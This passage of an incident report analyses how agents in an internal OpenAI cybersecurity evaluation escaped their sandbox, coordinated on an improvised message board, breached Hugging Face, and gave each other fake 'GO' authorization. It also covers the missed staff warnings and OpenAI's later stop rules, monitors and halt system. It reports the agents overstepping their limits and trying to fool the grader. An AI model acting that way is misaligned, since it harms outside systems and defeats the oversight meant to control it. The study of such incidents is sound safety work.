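| Notify the owner of any outside system | As soon as the intrusion is confirmed | The developer's head of security, with a deputy for weekends |

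The developer's engineer repeats the network test because it takes a few minutes and would have prevented all four of Anthropic's incidents. The hospital could have used the same check. If an engineer had compared the assistant's connections with the scope document on January 22, the last working day before the test, they could have corrected the leftover setting before any tester saw a patient's name.

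## Warnings that did not stop a test: OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026

An engineer running that network check at OpenAI in early July 2026 would probably have found nothing wrong, because the test environment had no direct connection to the internet. Models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation still got out of this environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI owned the models, ran the test and controlled the computers, so it could have stopped the test without anyone else's consent. Its staff noticed a problem three times before the intrusion, but each time the work continued or soon restarted.

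Most of the evidence about these decisions comes from the technical report OpenAI published on August 26. METR and Redwood Research studied how the agents behaved, but the terms of their work excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its response, so outsiders still depend on the company's account of who knew what.

### What the staff knew and what they decided

| Date | Who knew | What they knew | What happened to the work |
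|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team | An agent in training was using an improvised message board, and there had been forbidden internet access | No known halt |
| June 27 | On-call response staff | Agents in the evaluation were exchanging messages and moving through the research network | Staff advised that the run need not stop |
| July 4–5 | Incident responders | A shared service had crashed, and someone had taken full control of it | OpenAI paused some evaluations |
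| July 7 | Whoever approved the restart | Responders had fixed the weakness they knew about | Evaluations resumed |
| July 11–13 | Nobody at OpenAI, as far as is known | Nothing about the intrusion | Evaluations continued |
| July 19 | Security staff | Someone was using internal credentials in an unusual way | OpenAI began stopping active runs |
| July 20 | Security staff | The agents were probably behind the attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI informed Hugging Face and blocked the evaluation |

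The first warning came more than six weeks before the intrusion. OpenAI has not publicly identified the team that saw it, said whom that team told, or explained whether it could stop a training run. The company already had an incident response plan for AI safety, but it added a procedure for misaligned behavior only afterwards. In May, a team that saw an agent break a restriction apparently had to decide for itself whether to report it.

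OpenAI's Preparedness Framework committed it to pausing development once a model reached a "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). This commitment depended on how capable a model was, so it gave staff little guidance about an agent that had disobeyed a restriction. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical.

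On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to agents working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can exploit software flaws. The on-call staff knew these agents were using a shared service to communicate and move through the network, but the staff are not known to have discovered that agents had gained administrator access to that service the day before.

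Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the on-call staff "determined" that the evaluation could continue. OpenAI used the word "advised", which leaves open who made the decision. If the staff could only advise, someone else had the power to stop the run, and OpenAI hasn't said whether that person heard about the alert. The staff's judgment was also hard, because a cybersecurity evaluation is supposed to produce behavior that looks like an attack. But this activity was in OpenAI's own network, not on the programs the agents had permission to attack. Under the NIST manual's rule, testers would have paused at least the work on the affected systems.

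The third warning did interrupt the work. On July 4 the agents' heavy use crashed the shared service, and the next day responders found that someone had taken it over. They shut it down, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it. According to METR, OpenAI also paused some evaluations during the investigation and approved a restart on July 7.

The leaders in charge of that response did not know about the message board, although on-call staff had identified it eight days earlier. OpenAI therefore repaired the service without understanding what the agents had used it for. The earliest restarted run in METR's sample began at about 9 p.m. UTC on July 7, and agents were back on the internet about three hours later. OpenAI has not said who approved the restart or on what conditions. Before the restart, OpenAI could reasonably have required an explanation of why the agents had attacked the service.

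OpenAI staff could have ended the runs at any time during the intrusion, but nobody is known to have been watching closely enough to realize they should. The company monitored the written reasoning of many of its models, but not in these evaluations. Many of the agents, including all the main coordinators METR identified, stopped at the same time early on July 12. METR thinks some outside process killed them but doesn't know what it was. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

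Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16 without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer, to find out whether the attack had exposed its own data.

OpenAI connected the two events only after an alert at 12:03 p.m. UTC on July 19, when agents were already attacking its own infrastructure. The agents read 956 stored secrets that afternoon and created an administrator account at 4:48 p.m., nearly five hours after the alert. On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and the two companies realized they were investigating the same attack. OpenAI told the public on July 21.

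Shutting everything down took longer. By July 23, staff had reported stopping all work involving the research model's family, but on July 29 they found another version still running. Even people with clear authority to stop a model need an accurate list of where it is running.

### What the agents made of their limits

METR and Redwood Research found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated without permission, and that about 700 joined the attack. Nearly all were copies of an internal research model, and about 5 percent were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 percent quickly took part.

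The agents were instructed to exploit the target through one specified flaw and warned that any other method would fail. Some tasks may have been impossible under that restriction. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. Many agents had already worked out the correct answers by cheating, but believed the grader would check how they got them. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the grader. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

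METR had software examine between 10 and 30 transcripts for signs that the agents knew they were doing something unintended. It found strong evidence that agents often recognized this, and found no agent that concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another accepted that the attack was out of scope but continued because its task was impossible and its "peers" were doing it. The sample is too small to show what share of the 700 agents recognized that their actions were unintended.

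Few agents declined to take part. METR quotes one that refused and another that continued but held back from deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the post that accompanied OpenAI's technical report, quotes more refusals but gives no total. METR's figures imply that at most 53 of the 533 agents did not join quickly, and some of those may have been busy with other work.

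Alerting a person was rarer still. METR searched all of its roughly 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered it, less than half of one percent, and none that did it. One agent decided that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its task, and others saw no way to reach anyone, though they didn't look for one. Rules of engagement give human testers a contact to call, and test designers could give agents one too. But because so few of these agents considered alerting anyone, few would probably have used a contact without training to do so.

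Some agents asked each other for permission. One hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because the task didn't authorize it. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first continued, reasoning that "GO authorization arrived!" In another exchange, an agent vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, and the agent that had proposed it complied. The agents had created what looked like an authorization process, but none of them had the authority to permit the use of Hugging Face's computers.

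### A boundary that was set and enforced

The Anthropic models in the previous section had a false description of an open network, which made it easier to argue that they had misunderstood the scope. That argument is much weaker for OpenAI's agents, because OpenAI's controls denied them a direct route to the internet and many of them wrote that Hugging Face was out of bounds before they attacked it.

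Clearer instructions might still have helped. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often models compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. It found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the models ran with the software and standing instructions used for ChatGPT. However, OpenAI designed the measurement after learning what had gone wrong, and the result doesn't show that instructions alone would have contained thousands of agents working for days.

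When people misunderstand a scope, someone can find the mistake before the test by comparing the document, the prompt and the network. At OpenAI, the same checks could have found nothing wrong, because the agents found weaknesses that nobody knew about. The remaining protection was for someone to notice the breach and stop the run, which is why the June 27 decision matters.

### OpenAI's explanation and its critics

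OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, very persistent models, and messages that drew agents away from their goals. It accepts that training contributed. In some training runs, models earned rewards after getting around restrictions, which can reinforce the behavior. OpenAI had also switched off the safeguards it uses in its products.

The company's own evidence is hard to reconcile with the word "outlier," since the individual behaviors were not rare even if the full combination may have been. Agents had been communicating without permission and reaching the internet since May, and the more serious kinds of communication became more common during one training run. On July 19, a different internal model found material left by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access. In a July 28 update to its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged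 that models had accessed a few outside accounts during other evaluations.

OpenAI described the missed warnings slightly differently in a technical report and a post published the same day. In the report, it wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the post, it admitted a mistake, writing that they "should have", and blamed weaknesses in how it escalated warnings. OpenAI was still reviewing how its staff had handled the signals, so neither document explains why the on-call staff gave the advice they did.

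Critics had been pressing OpenAI for details since July. OpenAI responded to the first demands, covered in Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), by promising a technical report. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, had praised the collaboration in OpenAI's announcement. Four days later, he called for "radical transparency" and asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing to build defenses, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

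In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, cybersecurity expert Marcus Hutchins called the announcement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". The announcement's text gives that view some support. It included a chart of the models' abilities and invited other defenders to apply for access to them, but did not mention the warnings in May and June, which OpenAI may not yet have connected to the attack.

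Hutchins also pointed out that the law on AI-enabled hacking is unclear, because the offense depends on someone knowingly breaking in. If a court asked what OpenAI knew, the warnings before July 11 would be obvious evidence to examine first, although they were about the company's own network and forbidden internet access rather than an attack on Hugging Face. Axios reported in August that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI about the incident, and that other states had asked it to preserve documents.

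According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, AI safety experts took the incident as a sign that OpenAI had underestimated its models and that they had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability. If the experts were right, OpenAI's rule about pausing would already have applied in July. OpenAI invoked that level in August for a different model, Astra, citing preliminary evidence that it might meet the threshold (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*).

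### Who can stop a test now

OpenAI has since changed both the authority to stop a run and the means of doing it.

| Question | June and July 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Who may stop a run? | Unclear; on-call staff "advised" | Staff who receive the most severe alerts may end the experiment |
| What happens while the cause is uncertain? | The run continued | Staff are expected to pause it unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false |
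| How does the stop work? | Staff shut down one model family over several days | A central system halts a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order |
| Who approves a restart? | OpenAI has not named anyone | OpenAI has promised clearer rules, but no named role is public |

The 30-minute rule is the most important of these changes because it stops a run unless somebody establishes that it can continue, whereas the June 27 run continued by default. If the rule had been in force on July 19 and the alert had reached staff immediately, they would have had to pause the runs by about 12:33 p.m., some two hours before agents read the stored secrets.

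However, the rule covers only the most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary. The June 27 alert might have received a lower rating because at first it showed only suspicious activity inside the network. OpenAI is writing a scale that ties each kind of behavior, including unauthorized coordination between agents, to a required response.

In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some training, which Fortune described as the company's first in response to safety concerns. On September 20, another research model escaped a restricted training environment and gained limited internet access. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

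The September pause suggests that OpenAI had become more willing to stop. It paused on the day of the escape, whereas in the summer it took 22 days after the June 27 alert to stop the evaluation for good. But TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the company's kill switch had failed.

The central halt system came later. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes controls for research, internal use, and release. Frontier training now runs without a live internet connection. A Japanese news report on the announcement, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), adds that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

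The 35 seconds are counted from the order to stop. Nobody gave that order on June 27, so a faster switch would have changed nothing. The automatic stop addresses that problem better because it doesn't wait for a person to decide, but it works only if the monitoring detects the breach.

OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. These reviews would not have prevented the July incident, because the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. A check during research would be more relevant. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes full safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that the risk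 is acceptable, as an "aspirational north star".

### Whether the new controls work

The most specific evidence is a reconstruction by OpenAI, which says that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would have been ample time to stop the runs. But OpenAI had used what it knew about the incident to improve the monitors for its investigation, so they should be good at recognizing this one. The reconstruction is weaker evidence that they would catch a new kind of misbehavior, and it can't show whether the people who received the alert would have acted on it.

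OpenAI has also attacked its own defenses. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, describes how the company's strongest models tried to break out of the new offline environment. The attempts produced findings on escapes, routes to the internet and communication between isolated tasks. It is better that a red team finds such weaknesses than a model in training, but the findings also show that a stronger boundary still needs people and systems ready to halt a run.

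The September escape is the only known real emergency since OpenAI announced the new response rules. The pause was prompt, but the switch reportedly failed. The escape came before the central halt system, which has no public record of use in an emergency, and no outside evaluator is known to have published a test of that system.

OpenAI could provide better evidence by running unannounced drills and publishing how long each step took, from the first alert to the last output. Some drills should take place on weekends, because June 27 was a Saturday, the outage fell on the July 4 weekend, and July 19 was a Sunday.
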